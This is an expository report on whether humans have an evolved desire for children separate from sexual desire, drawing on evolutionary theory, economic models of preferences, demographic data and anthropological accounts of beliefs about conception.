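# Whether humans have an evolved desire for children distinct from sexual desire

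## The question and the answers that have been proposed

Researchers in evolutionary psychology, anthropology and demography disagree about whether humans have an evolved desire for children distinct from sexual desire. Some hold that humans do. Others hold that sexual desire led to pregnancies and tenderness towards infants kept the babies alive, so for most of human history nobody needed to want a child in advance.

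Couples who use contraception can have sex for years without conceiving, and many of them later stop using it on purpose. In *Think about it all the time*, Rotkirch (2026) discusses a song by the British singer Charli XCX about this decision. The singer visits friends in Stockholm, meets their baby, and on the way home asks her partner whether she should stop her birth control. She can have sex whichever way they decide, so sexual desire alone does not explain why she asks.

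The demographers John Hobcraft and Kathleen Kiernan asked in 1995 whether evolution predisposed people to have sex or to reproduce. Hobcraft (2003) points out in *Reflections on Demographic, Evolutionary, and Genetic Approaches* that either predisposition would have led to regular conceptions in a traditional society. The fact that people in the past had children therefore cannot settle the question. The two predispositions have different consequences once people can separate sex from conception. If people evolved only an inclination towards sex, contraception is enough to explain very low birth rates, but if they evolved a direct inclination to reproduce, other desires must be strong enough to override it.

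### Five things a person might want

The phrase "wanting children" conflates several motives for different things. Sexual desire, as used here, is the motivation to have sex, whether or not the person wants to conceive or could. Infant attraction is the desire for contact with babies, such as holding them, smelling them or making them laugh, and somebody else's baby will satisfy it. Parental attachment is the desire for what is good for a child already born. This bond with one particular child forms through pregnancy, birth or care, so it cannot explain why anyone set out to have that child.

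The desire for a child is the wish to have and raise a child who does not yet exist. It can be a calm, considered plan or a strong physical urge, which is popularly called "baby fever" and which this report calls baby longing. The two may have different causes, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Finally, a person might want genetic descendants as an end in itself. Someone with only this aim would see no point in adopting and would be delighted to learn that a sperm bank had used his donations fifty times. Few people seem to think this way, though dynastic ambition comes close. The economist Bryan Caplan, at Econlib (2010), cited biblical promises of descendants as numerous as the stars to suggest that people craved posterity long before Darwin. Even these promises are mixed cases, because they can offer power as well as offspring. In Genesis, God also promises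 Abraham that his descendants will hold their enemies' gates.

The dispute is about the desire for a child, but much of the evidence people offer for that desire concerns related feelings. A man who stops to admire the baby in every pram shows infant attraction, and a mother who would die for her daughter shows attachment. We can't infer from either example whether the person wanted a child beforehand.

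### Why a motive evolved and what it is for

Natural selection tends to favour traits that raise inclusive fitness, an individual's genetic contribution to later generations through offspring and through help to relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the idea in 1964. In its simplest form, a gene that inclines its bearers to help their kin can spread when

rB > C

where C is what the help costs the helper, counted in offspring forgone, B is what the relative gains, counted in extra offspring, and r is the relatedness between the two: one half for full siblings, one eighth for first cousins. Suppose a woman has one child fewer because she helps her sister, and the sister raises three more. The gain is ½ × 3 = 1.5 against a cost of 1, so the gene behind the helping can spread. Nobody has to do this sum, or care how it comes out. A childless aunt may therefore have done well by her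 genes, and she may have done it purely because she was fond of her nephews.

The reason a motive evolved can be quite different from what the motive aims at. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated the two in his four questions about behaviour, which *How It Works* (Vitzthum 2024) applies to human fertility. Tinbergen asked what function a feature has, how it evolved over time, how it develops in the individual, and by what mechanism it works. What a person wants is part of the mechanism, so saying that a motive evolved because it led to offspring answers the question about function but leaves open what the person wants.

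A proxy is something an animal is motivated to seek because it led to offspring in past environments. A taste for sweetness, the usual example, drew our ancestors to ripe fruit and now draws us to soft drinks. Some proxies are more remote from reproduction than others. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* sets out 15 kinds of goal that evolved motives might have, including copulation and surviving offspring, but also nutritious food, recognition of one's status, and knowledge of where the fruit trees are in blossom. On this view, a desire for a child would also be a proxy for inclusive fitness, but a much closer one than sex. The disagreement is about how close a proxy selection produced. The more remote the proxy, the more easily a new environment can break its link to offspring. Wachter (2003), in *Biodemography of Fertility and Family Formation*, applies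 this point to birth rates below replacement, arguing that appetites that once tended to increase a person's descendants may now reduce them.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because its effects helped ancestors reproduce. Calling a trait an adaptation is therefore a claim about its history, which Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, distinguishes from the observation that the trait happens to raise the number of births today. A by-product is a trait that accompanies an adaptation without having been favoured by selection for itself, as the navel accompanies the umbilical cord. Baby longing could be either. Even as a by-product, it could feel just as strong and be just as much a part of human biology.

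### The rival answers

The oldest answer is that sexual desire and care for infants were enough to keep people reproducing, without a separate desire for children. The sociologist William Graham Sumner anticipated the first part when he wrote that the burdens of procreation would have ended it had it not been "under the dominion of a great passion". Potts (1997) argues in *Sex and the Birth-Rate* that humans have innate drives to have sex and to nurture children as they arrive, but no predisposition towards any particular number of them. In his account, sex is frequent and mostly infertile, conception is a chance event, and sex also helps to bond the parents. The journalist Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes at Econlib in order to dispute him, says that natural selection made people love sex and then love "the consequences that materialize nine months later", without necessarily looking forward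 to them. The University of Melbourne's *Maternal instinct and biology* presents the same view for a general audience. Evolutionary researchers call the effect of contraception "adaptive lag". According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, the hypothesis is that selection never shaped human psychology to optimise family size, so behaviour becomes maladaptive once sex is separated from reproduction.

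Caplan objects to this in Bet On It's *Why Have Kids?* He argues that people have been able to have sex without reproducing since they worked out where babies come from, and that American soldiers who had received condoms during the Second World War came home and produced a baby boom. The example shows that access to contraception need not lower the birth rate, but it doesn't explain why the soldiers wanted families, and an evolved desire is only one possible explanation.

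A second view is that people learn to want children because those around them expect it. The classic statement of this view is *Social Devices for Impelling Women to Bear and Rear Children*, by the psychologist Leta Hollingworth (1916), which compares childbearing with soldiering. The group needs both, but both endanger and burden the individual, so those in power find ways to make people do them. Her examples include laws against spreading knowledge of birth control, paintings of the Madonna, and doctors who told newspapers that only abnormal women want no babies. Her strongest argument is, in effect, that no state would need to forbid abortion, infanticide and the desertion of infants if maternal instinct guaranteed a population.

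This is a good argument against an overpowering instinct in every woman, but a weaker one against any instinct at all, and Hollingworth did not claim that there was none. She expected that maternal instinct, if anyone measured it, would vary like other traits, with some women having none, most a moderate amount and a few a great deal. She also used the same term for the impulse to care for infants and the desire to become a parent, which are separate in the scheme above. A woman might have a strong impulse to care for infants but have learned her desire to become a parent.

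A third answer is that the desire for a child is a by-product of tenderness. Adults who respond warmly to babies will respond to babies who are not theirs, and this may lead them to want one of their own. *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011), a Kansas State University account of research on baby fever, describes the desire as misplaced nurturance. Foster (2000) comes closest to advocating this view, arguing in *The Limits to Low Fertility* that people have an evolved predisposition to nurture and, being aware of it, turn it into a conscious motive to have children. Like the first answer, this one starts from an evolved readiness to care for infants. However, Wright's version does not require people to want a child before they have one, whereas the misplaced-nurturance version tries to explain why they would.

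Others think that selection favoured the desire for a child directly, as a signal that the time is right. Pregnancy and child-rearing are very demanding for a human mother, and a birth at a bad moment could prevent later births or kill her. A feeling that grew stronger in good conditions and faded in bad ones would have been useful. Brase and Brase (2012) compare this hypothesis with its rivals in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, and Rotkirch has developed it into an account of "reproductive cues". She notes that the body already does something similar, since a woman with very little body fat stops menstruating. In her account, baby fever encourages having a child now, as do falling in love, holding friends' babies and having relatives who will help. Loneliness, money worries and fear of pregnancy discourage it.

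Rotkirch acknowledges that the same event could either discourage or encourage childbearing. A deadly epidemic might suppress it through stress, delay it until conditions improve, or hasten it because people expect shorter lives. Unless defenders of the hypothesis say beforehand which response they expect and from whom, almost any pattern of births will fit it.

The last answer is that the wish for a child is part of a wider wish to leave something of oneself behind. In *Explaining Below-Replacement Fertility and Increasing Childlessness in Wealthy Countries*, Aarssen and Altman (2006) call this wider wish "legacy drive" and suppose that selection favoured it because, for most of the past, children were the main thing a person could leave. People can now leave a book or a business instead.

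Several of these answers could be true together. *Why Have Children in the 21st Century?* (Morgan and King, 2001) considers genes that make sex and parenthood pleasurable, social pressure, and people's calculations of what children are worth to them. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* concludes that evolved desires, trade-offs over the course of life and social norms are all needed to explain fertility in rich countries. If custom amplified a small inherited inclination, observers would find the result hard to distinguish from custom alone.

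### What would count as evidence

The psychology behind fertility decisions is poorly understood, according to McAllister, Pepper and colleagues (2016) in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation*. It helps to decide in advance what an evolved desire for a child should look like. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating Evidence of Psychological Adaptation*, list complexity, efficiency and universality among the signs of an adaptation. For this desire, there are five things to check.

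One question is whether the desire for children is separate from sexual desire. If the two always rose and fell together, in the same people and at the same times, we would have little reason to call them two motives. Separateness alone would not show that the desire for children evolved, because a wish people had learned from their parents would also be separate from sexual desire.

An evolved desire for children should also appear across cultures, including those with very different family arrangements. But finding it everywhere would not prove that it evolved, because every lasting society needs children and may well teach people to want them. Vitzthum points out that Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations make up about 12% of humanity and live in conditions unlike those of most of the human past, so a survey of American students cannot establish that anything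 is universal.

The signalling hypothesis depends on the desire for children responding to relevant circumstances, such as a reliable partner, enough food, or kin close by. Anyone who thinks sensibly about parenthood will also take these things into account, so the most informative cases would be those in which the feeling shifts before the person has reasoned about them, or against what the reasoning recommends.

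Genetic variation is the easiest of the tests to misread. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within one population that is associated with genetic differences. If people differ in their desire for a child partly for genetic reasons, selection can act on those differences. But heritability does not show what the genes do. The psychiatrist Michael Rutter, quoted by Wachter, calls the heritability of fertility "completely uninformative with respect to causal mechanisms". Low heritability would not count against an adaptation either, because selection tends to reduce genetic variation in traits that matter greatly to reproduction, and a desire that everyone had in equal strength would have a heritability of zero.

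The most demanding requirement is that the desire could have changed how many children people left in past environments, because selection cannot favour a desire that has no effect on reproduction. If women conceived regularly whether or not they wanted to, those who longed for a baby would have left no more descendants than those who did not. *Fertility Preference Inversely Related to 'Legacy Drive' in Women* (Aarssen and Altman, 2012) argues that this was women's situation through most of history, because men largely controlled their fertility. The desire could have mattered only if it led people to do something that sexual desire alone would not, such as seeking sex in order to conceive, choosing a partner with children in mind, or keeping a pregnancy or a newborn that they might otherwise have given up.

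## Evolutionary theory: why selection might or might not produce a desire for children

Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, but several evolutionary psychologists argue that a desire to spread one's genes could not work, because no mind can judge every choice by its effect on fitness. Their argument leaves room for a narrower desire to have a child. Whether selection would have favoured that desire depends on how much it added to the effects of sexual desire and tenderness towards infants, which theorists disagree about.

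### Why no mechanism can pursue fitness in general

Genes influence behaviour only by building the mechanisms that produce it. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, compare this to digestion. Genes build teeth, saliva and an acid-filled stomach, which digest food. Anyone who thinks that people maximise their fitness therefore has to say what mechanism could do it. One candidate is a single rule, "do whatever maximises your inclusive fitness". A woman who followed this rule would need an observable measure to compare her options, and Cosmides and Tooby suppose that she uses the number of grandchildren she will have by the end of her life.

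They then ask her to choose between eating fruit and eating faeces. She can't live two lives that differ only in diet and count the grandchildren in each. She could watch other people, but they differ in many ways besides what they eat, and she would have to wait two generations for the result. Copying her neighbours helps only if they have already solved the problem. People avoid faeces because the smell disgusts them, a specific inherited reaction that dung flies don't share, since the same smell attracts them.

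The rule also fails when a tiger is bounding towards her, because she has no time to estimate how many grandchildren would follow from each possible response. She also can't learn one lesson and apply it everywhere. Helping her brother when he needs it is usually good for her fitness, but having sex with him is usually bad for it, as is going near him when he has an infectious disease. She could not recognise her mistakes in all these cases by looking for a single kind of outcome. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people must have many specialised mental programs, each with a goal that used to correlate with fitness.

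Symons uses the same argument against a rule about children. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had suggested in 1988 that varied social behaviour might come from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons replies that this would be like a chess program containing only the instruction to win. He also points out that people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They can see that some couples of ordinary means have very large families, but few choose to do the same.

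This argument is convincing against a single rule that has to settle every choice a person makes, but a desire for a child would only have to influence some of those choices. Someone can want a child and also get hungry and fear tigers. Similarly, a chess program needs more than the instruction to win, but a working one does contain a definition of checkmate. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, warn against treating evolution's "goal" as the organism's goal, but they accept that some parts of the mind do seek goals, by adjusting behaviour until the world matches a state that the mind represents. Having a child could be such a state.

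Having children would also be a much easier goal to pursue than fitness. A woman cannot perceive her inclusive fitness, which depends on cousins she may never meet and descendants born after her death. But she can count her children, and she knows within a year or two of trying whether she has had one.

A woman who wants a child must still know what produces one, which raises the question of what our ancestors understood about conception. She must also choose a partner and a time. Cosmides and Tooby imagine a woman who has sex with a close relative and later loses the baby. She can't tell what caused the loss because she has done many other things in the meantime. Even a woman who badly wanted a child would need other inherited feelings, such as an aversion to sex with her brother, to have one that survived. A desire for children could therefore have evolved alongside these feelings but not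 in place of them.

The small families that Symons mentions show that people don't try to have as many children as possible. People could still have a desire for children, because a person can want two very much and not want a third. Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, says economists usually assume that parents care about the number of their children, how healthy and well educated each one is, and everything else they could do with their time and money. Economists take these preferences as given and don't model their origin. Doubling both the number of children and the amount spent on each takes four times the money, so parents who become richer may choose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

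Lam admits that the model is very flexible. He writes that if Italy's total fertility rate (the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates) were 6.0, economists could easily explain that too. A country's birth rate is therefore poor evidence of how much its people want children.

### Why a desire for offspring would not be enough

Economists who study the evolution of preferences ask the opposite question: why do people care about anything besides offspring, if offspring are what count in evolution? Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it cared only about its descendants. It would eat, court and have sex whenever doing so led to more descendants. A creature that misunderstands the world can do better if it also enjoys some of these activities.

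Selection can easily make a sexual urge a little stronger or weaker, but it is much harder for selection to produce an animal born knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth, and that this chance varies with the partner's age and health.

The model of Samuelson and Swinkels contains one decision. A person can accept an option, such as a risky chance to eat, or reject it. Accepting leads to reproductive success with probability p, and rejecting leads to it with probability q. She has only rough estimates of the two. Success is worth 1 to her, and the act of accepting is worth y, whatever comes of it. She accepts if

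y + (her estimate of p − her estimate of q) > 0

The best value of y depends on the cases in which she is almost undecided, because a small bonus changes her choice only in those cases. If she values the option correctly on average in these cases, the best y is zero and she needs to care only about success. If she tends to undervalue the option in these cases, she will have more descendants if she also likes it for its own sake.

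In one example, q is always one third, but the person doesn't know this, and her guesses about it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. She does know p, which is also spread evenly between 0 and 1. When p equals her guess about q, she thinks accepting makes no difference. But p averages one half in those cases, so accepting is better by one sixth on average. If she cared only about success, she would turn down too many good chances. The best correction is a bonus of one third for accepting.

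### Rayo and Robson's model

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, study the same puzzle with a different model. They write about "Nature" as if it were an employer who gives a worker incentives. This is shorthand for a long process of trial and error, in which people with more useful desires left more descendants. The model has five quantities:

- s is information about stable features of the world, such as the value of fatty food. Selection has had time to shape desires around it, so in the shorthand "Nature knows s".
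- t is what the individual can observe for herself, such as where the game is today.
- σ is the true state of the world, about which s and t both give imperfect information.
- x is the action she chooses.
- y is her fitness, meaning her number of offspring adjusted for their quality. It depends on x and σ.

If she knew s as well as t, she could care only about offspring and still choose as well as possible. If her desires could instead adjust to every detail of t, she wouldn't have to think, because she would like the right action in every situation. Rayo and Robson consider neither case realistic. For example, people aren't born knowing that their children will be healthier if the other parent has a compatible immune system, but such partners seem to smell good to them. Rayo and Robson therefore study a person who knows t but not s, and whose desires reflect s but not t.

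They prove that such a person will always make the best choice if she maximises the average value of

U = y + α(x, s)

Here α is a built-in bonus or penalty for the action itself. The proof needs some conditions, mainly that a higher σ always makes more of the action worthwhile. They also prove that U = y, a desire only for offspring, is almost never the best.

A case with numbers makes this easier to follow. Let x be the amount of fatty food a woman goes out to get, and let

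σ = s + t + noise

where the noise averages zero. Her fitness is σx − x²/2, so each unit of food is worth σ to her and the cost of getting it rises with the square of the amount. She can't observe s. Over all the environments she might have been born into it averages zero, so she assumes that it is zero. In fact s = 2, and today she observes t = 1.

If she cares only about offspring, she chooses x = 1, because she expects σ to be 1 and so maximises x − x²/2. But the true average of σ is 3, so her expected fitness is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. She would have done best with x = 3, which gives 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

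Rayo and Robson's formula gives the bonus that would correct her choice. For any amount of food x to be the best choice, she would have to observe t = x − s. A woman who observed this would expect σ to be x − s, and would think that slightly more food changed her fitness by (x − s) − x = −s per unit. The bonus must cancel this out to stop her from choosing too little, so it has to be s per unit. Here s = 2, so α = 2x. With this bonus, she maximises x − x²/2 + 2x and chooses x = 3.

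| Her choice | Fitness she expects | Built-in bonus | Total she maximises | True expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x = 3 | −1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The fitness figures are relative to getting no food. As far as she can tell, choosing three units of food over one lowers her fitness by 2 units, but she likes the food so much that she chooses three anyway. She is wrong about the effect on her fitness and ends up with more descendants.

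If s later fell to zero and her tastes stayed the same, she would still choose three units, although the best choice would now be one. Her liking for fat really would then reduce her fitness by 2 units. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that desires that worked well for hunter-gatherers may not be the best ones now, and they mention contraception as one of the biggest changes.

The bonus matters most when inherited information is much more reliable than the individual's own. In a second example, Rayo and Robson suppose that selection has favoured a pull towards a particular action. If the inherited information is four times as precise as what the person can observe, this pull gets four times as much weight as fitness in her desires. If her own information is perfect, the pull gets no weight, and she can safely care only about offspring. If the inherited information is perfect, she has no desire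 for offspring at all.

They illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, who worries more about polar bears than rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many of them. A strong inherited fear of polar bears does little harm, because there is rarely a good reason to approach one. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, so that decision is better left to their judgement.

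In the abstract of a revised version, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2013), Rayo and Robson say more generally that how strongly people want something depends on how ignorant they are of its significance for fitness, not just on how much it contributes to fitness. They also apply the model to the demographic transition, the long fall in birth rates that has accompanied rising incomes. The 2012 draft already cited this fall as evidence that people will readily have fewer children to consume more of other things.

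### What the models leave open

The formula U = y + α(x, s) may look like proof that people want offspring for their own sake and want food as well. Rayo and Robson caution that the division between y and x is not unique. Fitness depends on x and σ, so anyone can rewrite U without mentioning y. In the case above, what the woman maximises is

U = σx − x²/2 + 2x

This could equally describe a woman who wants children and also has a weakness for fat, or one who has never thought about children but likes fat, likes it more under some conditions than others, and dislikes the work of getting it. Both would make the same choices. The theorem rules out people who want nothing except offspring, but it doesn't establish whether people want offspring at all. Samuelson and Swinkels don't settle this either, because they assume that a person values success and then work out what else that person should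 value.

To tell the two women apart, we would need a situation in which an action no longer leads to offspring and both women know it. Contraception creates this situation for sex, so couples' decisions to stop using it are informative.

More recently, Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, point out that although children are easy to count, nobody has enough of them to learn much from the count. Suppose a person must choose between two ways of living. The first leads to two children with probability two thirds and one child with probability one third, and the second reverses these probabilities. She tries each once, keeps whichever gave her more children, and tosses a coin if they gave the same number. She will settle on the worse one a third of the time. Someone who inherits a liking for the better one will always choose it and will average 1.67 children,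 against 1.56 for the experimenter once she has settled.

The example explains why people should have inherited tastes for food and sex rather than having to learn what these are good for from the births of their own children. But it is an objection to using children as feedback, and people can want a child without doing that. Once they have learned from others how children are conceived, they don't need to experiment.

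### A desire that depends on circumstances

The best case for a separate desire for a child is that it helps to time births (the signalling hypothesis). A badly timed baby endangers the mother and competes with any older child who still needs feeding and carrying.

Whether a woman would have more surviving children by delaying her next baby can depend on how much help she has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has a one-year-old who has an 80% chance of reaching adulthood if she waits two years before having another baby. The later baby would have a 70% chance of being born and reaching adulthood, allowing for the risk that she dies or becomes infertile in the meantime. By waiting, she can expect 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 surviving children. If she has the baby now, she can't feed both properly and each has a 50% chance, so she can expect only 1. But if her own mother lives nearby and helps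 to feed them, each child might have an 80% chance even if she has the baby now. She could then expect 1.6 surviving children, so she would do better not to wait.

Selection couldn't have fixed in advance whether a woman should have a baby, because that depends on whether her mother is alive, whether her partner is reliable and whether there is enough food. Rayo and Robson call this sort of information t. A woman whose wish for a baby responded to these conditions could have left more surviving children than one whose wish never changed. Cosmides and Tooby expect many evolved programs to work this way, so that people with the same psychology behave differently in different circumstances. One circumstance they list is the number of siblings a person can rely on for support. They also expect adaptations to fit best in situations that have been common, have recurred over a long period and have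 had large effects on fitness. Births have certainly had large effects on fitness, but it is less certain that people in the past often made decisions about them.

The argument's weakness is that other mechanisms could have had the same effect. Breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, which spaces births whatever the parents want. Hunger and exhaustion might also have reduced sexual desire in bad times. A wish for a child would have improved on these mechanisms only if it changed what people did. For example, a woman whose sexual desire hadn't changed might have weaned a toddler early because she wanted another baby, or avoided sex because she didn't.

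The advantage of having children at a good time is a reason to look for a desire for children that depends on circumstances, but it isn't evidence that such a desire exists. Surveys of when people long for a baby can test part of this hypothesis, though sensible planning would produce many of the same patterns.

### A need to nurture instead

Foster defends a rival account in which selection produced only a need to nurture, and the conscious wish for children comes from that need. Someone who enjoys looking after babies, and knows how to have one, has a reason to want a child even if she inherited no desire for one.

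Samuelson and Swinkels's model makes this account more plausible. They argue that an action needs built-in appeal only to the extent that people don't foresee its result or don't care about it. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate taste for courtship. Likewise, someone who likes nurturing babies and knows that pregnancy leads to them doesn't need a separate taste for having children.

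This reasoning assumes that people can foresee what a child will mean to them. People who haven't yet had a child may be unable to imagine parental attachment. If people who hesitated over having a child tended to undervalue it, selection could have favoured an extra desire that led them to have one. If they tended to overvalue it, selection could have favoured reluctance. The theory doesn't determine which mistake our ancestors made, or whether they hesitated at all.

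The order in which these abilities evolved may also matter. *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (Korb and Brumley, 2015) suggests that animals acted on feelings alone before they could predict the results of their actions. The paper tests this idea in a simulation where agents inherit a liking for one of two actions, along with estimates of how often each leads to reproduction. When likings evolved first, they became positively associated with fitness, and the association remained after prediction evolved. The simulation illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because the correlations in the first set of experiments were only around 0.01 in either direction.

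Korb and Brumley also accuse the economists of believing that what people enjoy is unrelated to fitness. This is unfair to Samuelson and Swinkels, who generally expect an action with a large benefit to carry a large utility. But the suggestion about order fits Foster's account well. Animals mated and cared for their young long before any of them could imagine a child who did not yet exist, so a desire for such a child would have evolved after the motives that already led to mating and care.

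Foster and the defenders of a timing mechanism can agree that the wish for a child has evolved roots, but they differ over what it should vary with. If Foster is right, people who most enjoy looking after babies should generally want children most. If the wish is a timing mechanism, it should rise and fall with a person's circumstances even if her feelings about babies stay the same.

By 2000, birth rates in many industrialised countries had been below replacement for thirty years, and demographers were asking whether the rates could fall further. Foster thought they had probably already reached their lower limit, because the need to nurture, together with social pressure, would ensure that most women wanted at least one child.

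As a forecast of national birth rates, this was wrong. South Korea's total fertility rate fell from about 1.5 in 2000 to 0.72 in 2023. Finland's fell from about 1.7 to below 1.3 over the same period, despite generous support for parents. When Foster was writing, the rates in Italy and Spain were between 1.2 and 1.3, among the lowest in western Europe. She took that level to be the floor, and South Korea's rate went far below it.

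Foster's reason for the forecast may still be correct. The total fertility rate for a single year drops when women postpone births, even if they eventually have just as many children. Even if women averaged only 0.72 children over their lifetimes, most could still become mothers. For example, 51% would be mothers if those who had children had 1.4 each. Her claim was also about what women want, and women who want a child don't always have one.

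The fall in birth rates is harder to interpret because Foster's forecast relied on two causes, the need to nurture and social pressure. If the pressure weakened after 2000, births could have fallen while the need to nurture stayed just as strong. The forecast would have been a better test of her theory if she had said how many children people would have without the pressure.

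## Anthropological evidence: knowledge of conception and the wish for children

Selection could favour a wish for a child only if the wish affected births, so it matters what people knew about conception and how much control they had over it. A mistaken belief about conception could work as well as a true one if it led a woman who wanted a baby to have more sex. Anthropologists have collected a good deal of evidence on what people know about conception, but less on whether they want children for their own sake.

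### What other animals know

The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth writes in Scientific American's *What Animals Know about Where Babies Come from* that nobody has tested whether animals understand reproduction. She infers that they don't, mainly from experiments on how apes reason. The primatologist Daniel Povinelli found that some chimpanzees could learn to sort objects by the effort of lifting them, but did no better than chance when they had to sort objects from heavy to light without lifting them first. Dunsworth concludes that the chimpanzees had no idea of weight as an unseen cause. Impregnation is also unseen, and a baby appears only months later, whereas researchers have observed apes planning only a few days ahead at most. An ape that did make the connection would have no language to explain it to others.

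This evidence is indirect, because sorting weights is very different from connecting sex with birth. Dunsworth adds that apes who understood conception would behave differently. For example, females who wanted to avoid pregnancy might hide while they were fertile. Male gorillas kill the infants of rivals they have defeated, but selection could produce this behaviour without any understanding of paternity if males become less aggressive by the time their own infants arrive.

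Dunsworth and Anne Buchanan write in an *Aeon* essay, quoted in Wheat & Tares' *sex makes babies* (2017), that "no species knowingly has sex for procreation except us". If they are right, sexual desire and care for the young are enough to keep every other species going. A wish for a future child could then have evolved only after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and probably only after our ancestors could talk.

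### What people have believed about conception

In 1899 Baldwin Spencer and Frank Gillen reported that the Aranda of central Australia did not regard pregnancy as the direct result of sex. They believed a woman conceived when a spirit child entered her, often near a particular rock or waterhole. Hiatt (1996), in *Conception and misconception*, traces the century of argument that followed. In one puzzling early report, the people of the Tully River in Queensland told Walter Roth that sex did not cause pregnancy in humans, but they accepted that it did in animals.

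Later fieldworkers found that answers about conception depended on whom they asked and how. Murngin men in Arnhem Land told Lloyd Warner that their children had come to them as spirits in dreams, and he concluded that they knew nothing of the physical process. On a second trip he asked several old men what semen was for. They looked at him in disbelief and said it made babies. Among the Walbiri, men told Mervyn Meggitt that the entry of the spirit mattered more than copulation, while women told his wife that copulation and menstrual blood were what mattered.

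Senior men at Jigalong, on the edge of the Gibson Desert, called Robert Tonkinson before a meeting and rebuked him for discussing semen and menstrual blood, which they considered a dangerous and forbidden subject. One of his informants thought the old men were lying to cover their embarrassment. Tonkinson suspected his informants had learned some of their physiology from Europeans.

Hiatt concludes that it is impossible to generalise about Aboriginal beliefs on conception. He also explains that it was hard to discover that sex causes pregnancy because there were no women who never had sex to compare with the others. Girls went to their husbands before puberty, so they had sex for years without conceiving, and some couples never had a child.

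The other famous case is the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, where Bronislaw Malinowski worked during the First World War. He reported that the islanders were ignorant of physical fatherhood. *The Meaning of Paternity and the Virgin Birth Debate* (Delaney, 1986) describes their belief that a woman conceives when an ancestral spirit enters her. Sex only "opens the way", which can also be done by other means. The islanders challenged Malinowski to explain why, if sex caused pregnancy, people had sex almost daily but women conceived so rarely. The objection was reasonable, because unmarried girls had many lovers and few babies. A reviewer in The Spectator (1929) complained that nobody had satisfactorily explained this. Irregular ovulation, which is common in the first years after girls' periods begin, is probably part of the explanation.

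Malinowski was not a neutral witness. Pulman (2004), in *Malinowski and Ignorance of Physiological Paternity*, shows that Malinowski had given ignorance of physical fatherhood a crucial role in a 1913 book, before he reached the islands, and could not accept being contradicted about it.

For the evolution of a wish for children, whether people's theory of conception was correct matters less than whether it gave them a reason to have sex. The Wik Monkan of Cape York believed that an embryo forms as semen builds up in the womb, so a single act is not enough. Many Amazonian peoples believe in partible paternity, meaning that several men can father one child if they all have sex with the mother around the time of her pregnancy. Both theories are wrong, but a woman who held either of them and wanted a baby would have had sex often, which makes conception more likely. Even the Trobriand theory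 gave such a woman a reason to have some sex. Her wish would have been useless only if she believed that sex was irrelevant to conception. W. E. H. Stanner came close to finding this belief among the Murinbata, who told him that a woman had to have lost her virginity but that sex otherwise had nothing to do with conception.

Hiatt doubts that knowledge of conception ever mattered much to survival or reproduction, since men did not need to understand the role of semen to copulate frequently. This is persuasive for people who already had plenty of sex, but people did sometimes act on the connection between sex and conception. In Western Australia, A. R. Radcliffe-Brown found a ritual for increasing sexual desire that people performed explicitly to increase the population.

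### Wanting a child and wanting what children bring

Aboriginal women tended to tell anthropologists that they married out of sexual desire rather than a desire for children. This finding, which Hiatt takes from a review by Francesca Merlan, fits the view that sex came first and children followed. However, these women had married before they could conceive, so their reasons for marrying may be weak evidence of whether they wanted a baby five years later.

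Better evidence of such a wish comes from Trobriand research on a different subject, the afterlife. Jarillo, Darrah and colleagues, in *Where are our ancestors?*, interviewed 92 islanders because Malinowski had reported a local belief that the dead are regularly reborn. Of the islanders interviewed, 62% rejected rebirth outright. Another 33 people thought it possible, 26 of them only for those who had died as infants. When the interviewers asked why a dead infant might come back, people explained that somebody has to ask for it. An infertile woman can have a medium beg an ancestral spirit to bring her a child. A couple who have lost a baby can ask for a replacement, and a family may ask because its matrilineage, the descent group traced through women, is in danger of dying out.

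Mosko (2020), in *Reincarnation redux*, disputes what the interviews imply about Malinowski, who had recorded wide disagreement among the islanders. But the dispute is about reincarnation and does not cast doubt on the requests for children. In an earlier article on Trobriand magic, Mosko notes that Malinowski also knew of spells meant to make village women pregnant.

People who petition spirits for a baby clearly want a child who does not yet exist, and they want it enough to act. Their motives differ, though. A family that fears extinction wants an heir, and a girl is more useful because she can continue the line. The bereaved couple seem to want a child to bring up. Nobody asked the infertile woman about her motive, so she might want an heir, a child to bring up, or an escape from her neighbours' pity.

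In the Turkish village that Delaney studied, the wish for an heir is easier to see. Villagers said that the man plants a seed containing the whole child and that the woman is the field in which it grows. In their view only a son could carry on the seed, so women kept having children until they had a son. People said that the hearth of a man without sons had gone out. A couple who try again after four daughters already have children, so something other than a desire for a child must be driving them. Their first pregnancy is harder to interpret, because they would have tried for it whether they longed for a baby or needed an heir.

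Surveys in countries with high birth rates ask people how many children they would like. In Niger's 2012 Demographic and Health Survey, women gave an average ideal of about nine and men about eleven, when the total fertility rate was 7.6. These people wanted children, rather than simply accepting them as a result of sex. But parents may be reluctant to name a number smaller than the family they have, and they may want a large family partly for the labour, security and respect it brings.

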